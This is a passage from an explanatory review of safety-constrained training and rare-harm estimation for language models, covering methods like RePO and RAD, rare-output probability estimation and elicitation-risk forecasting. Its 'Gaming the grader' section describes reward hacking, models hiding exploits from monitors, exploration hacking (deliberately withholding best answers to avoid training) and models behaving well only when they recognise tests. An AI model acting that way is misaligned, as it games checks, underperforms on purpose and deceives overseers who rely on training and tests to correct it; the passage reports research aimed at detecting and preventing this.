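| RePO, GPT-4 | Llama3.2-3B | 22.0 | 45.9 | 68.6 |
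| RAD, cost model | Qwen2.5-3B | 55 | 93 | 97 |

RePO's advantage holds under both graders, but its measured safety rate differs greatly between them. The cost model that supplied RePO's training signal rated 96.1% of its responses safe. GPT-4, an independent grader, rated only 72.0% safe, though it judged responses to mostly different prompts and also gave the untrained model a lower safety rate than the cost model did.

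RAD's results are mixed. The paper reports that its models consistently produced more safe responses than Safe RLHF, but two of the seven versions, including the one with equal weights, produced fewer on average. The CVaR version had a lower cost in the tail than Safe RLHF, as intended, but its average cost was higher and its responses were less helpful. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini chose the CVaR version in 28.6% of comparisons and Safe RLHF in 24.9%, a difference well within the variation between runs. A version that gave gradually more weight to higher costs had a clearer lead over Safe RLHF, 30.4% to 20.7%.

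A tail can also be the worst responses to a single prompt. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 method that maximises the average reward over the worst fraction of responses to each prompt. This helps when the model occasionally gives a bad answer to an ordinary question. If the danger comes from a rare kind of prompt, the worst responses to other prompts contain no information about it.

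Other researchers have changed how the penalty works. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes its response. Removing this step restores the model's original behaviour, just as removing the shield restores the robot's.

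### Estimating a probability too small to sample

None of these training methods measures a one-in-a-million risk. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a deliberately simple version of that problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The task is to estimate how often a model ranks a chosen token first as its next output, when inputs are drawn from a probability distribution the developer specifies.

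The researchers used three small models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of input, including random English words and fragments of computer code. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They then picked 256 target tokens for each model and kind of input, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. For the rarest tokens, a random sample of that size has about a one in 15,000 chance of containing the token.

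Two of their four methods use importance sampling, which the robot's designer used to make falls common in a simulator. If $p(x)$ is the true probability of an input and $M_t(x)$ is the model's score for the target token, one method samples inputs from

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{M_t(x)/T},$$

where $T$ controls how strongly it favours high scores. It changes one token of the input at a time, using the model's gradients to find promising replacements, and weights each result by $p(x)/q(x)$. The other method is simpler and adjusts the probability of each input token separately.

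The remaining two methods work without finding an input that produces the target. One records the model's internal activations just before the output and splits each set into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, treating them as independent, so 65,536 real samples yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The other fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

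Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ with the loss

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high, which suits safety work because underestimating a danger is usually the worse mistake. Both importance sampling methods did better than recombining activations, and the bell curve was barely better than guessing the same number for every token. The simpler importance sampling method did best on the smaller models, and the one that changes whole inputs did best on the larger ones, probably because tokens interact more in larger models.

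Importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code designed so that finding an input that produces it is practically impossible. The probability of a given code is still easy to estimate by treating the output as random. They therefore remain interested in activation-based methods, despite the weaker results.

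*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces a new loss for comparing estimates and a method that reaches the rare event in stages. If there are six stages and each has a one in ten chance of following from the one before, the final event has a probability of one in a million. The developer only has to estimate probabilities of about 0.1. The target is still a single token. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer could filter out a dangerous token. But the behaviours that worry people usually involve long responses or a series of actions.

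### Forecasting from a small test

To study realistic harms, Jones and colleagues took a sample of queries and measured the elicitation probability of each, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a query 9,999 times in 10,000, the elicitation probability is 0.0001, but a test with one response would probably record the query as safe.

A developer can compute the probability that a language model will write a particular harmful sentence, even if the model never writes it. The model calculates a probability for every token, and the probability of the sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For the robot, this would be like knowing the risk of each crossing without waiting for a fall.

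Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. The forecast assumes that, for large $n$,

$$-\ln Q(n) = c\,n^{-k}.$$

Jones and colleagues fit the constants $c$ and $k$ to the ten most dangerous queries in the test. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is $10^{-2.67}$ (about 1 in 460) for the worst query in 10,000 and $10^{-1.78}$ (about 1 in 60) for the worst in 100,000.

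To test this, they generated up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries.

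The average error was much larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Relying on a single forecast could badly mislead a developer. In a smaller test that counted any response containing a key piece of harmful information, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

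Jones and colleagues also forecast how often different instructions would lead a model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Their forecasts were off by about one order of magnitude on average, compared with four for the simpler method. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect what it does in open-ended situations.

Many small risks can add up even when no single query is dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response is 63%. Forecasts of total risk based on 1,000 test queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

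In all these tests, the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same source, and the deployment set was at most about 1,000 times larger than the evaluation set. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Users may also find new ways to attack the model, and the ten worst test queries may not resemble the worst real ones.

### Gaming the grader

All the constrained methods treat the cost model's score as the harm itself, so a language model can appear safer by producing responses whose harm the cost model underestimates. Peng and colleagues had to scale their training signals carefully to keep the language model from writing meaningless text that scored well.

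Some exploits are harder for a person to spot than nonsense. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls reward gaming in coding tasks a well-documented problem in the most capable models. It cites 2025 work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, as evidence that recent models knowingly act against what the user wants in such tasks. Developers usually fix each reward they catch a model exploiting, but AISI warns that this probably leaves the exploits that are harder to catch. Penalising behaviour that a monitor can see may also teach a model to hide it. AISI cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which some forms of supervision led to reward hacking that was increasingly hard to spot.

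A reward model trained on human judgments can reproduce people's mistakes. If annotators approve code with a subtle flaw because checking it takes too long, the reward model learns to approve similar code, and training then rewards the language model for producing it. The problem gets worse with stronger models because their work is harder for people to check.

A model could also keep a behaviour out of training. In exploration hacking, it deliberately withholds its best answers so that further training does not change how it behaves. AISI lists whether this happens in practice as an open question. It would defeat a penalty because the penalised behaviour would never occur during training, as with a robot that by chance never crosses the bridge.

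Deliberate avoidance would also undermine the rule of three, because the test episodes would no longer be a representative sample of real ones. The Alignment Project's *Probabilistic Methods*, a call for research from an international fund, considers AI systems that try to evade supervision and act harmfully only in the rare cases where supervision will fail. Such a model could pass any number of tests if it recognised them as tests. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of a catastrophe over a range of inputs broad enough to include any situation the model might encounter after deployment, but their experiments are far from that scale.

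### Which control-task results researchers have tested

In language models, as in small control tasks, an average can be acceptable despite many violations, and a multiplier that changes during training can do better than fixed weights. The evidence comes from models with three to seven billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

The tests of Safe RLHF, RePO and RAD all began with models that gave harmful responses about half the time, so the tests measure how well each method reduces a common harm. If the harm were as rare as the robot's fall, most batches would contain no example of it, whether the method limited the average harm or the tail.

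Importance sampling has worked for much rarer events, but only for single tokens in models with at most four layers. Those experiments also measured probabilities but did not include training to lower them. Wu and Hilton note that a developer could train a model to reduce the estimated probability of a harmful behaviour. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, in which the developer searches for inputs that cause the harm and trains on them. None of these experiments trained a language model against a one-in-a-million harm and then measured how often the harm still occurred.

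The formal guarantees of shielding are harder to transfer to language models. A shield can enforce a rule such as "do not delete files outside this folder", because a program can check each action before the model carries it out. But no program can check with certainty whether medical advice will injure someone, so a shield for such advice would depend on a learned grader and inherit its errors.
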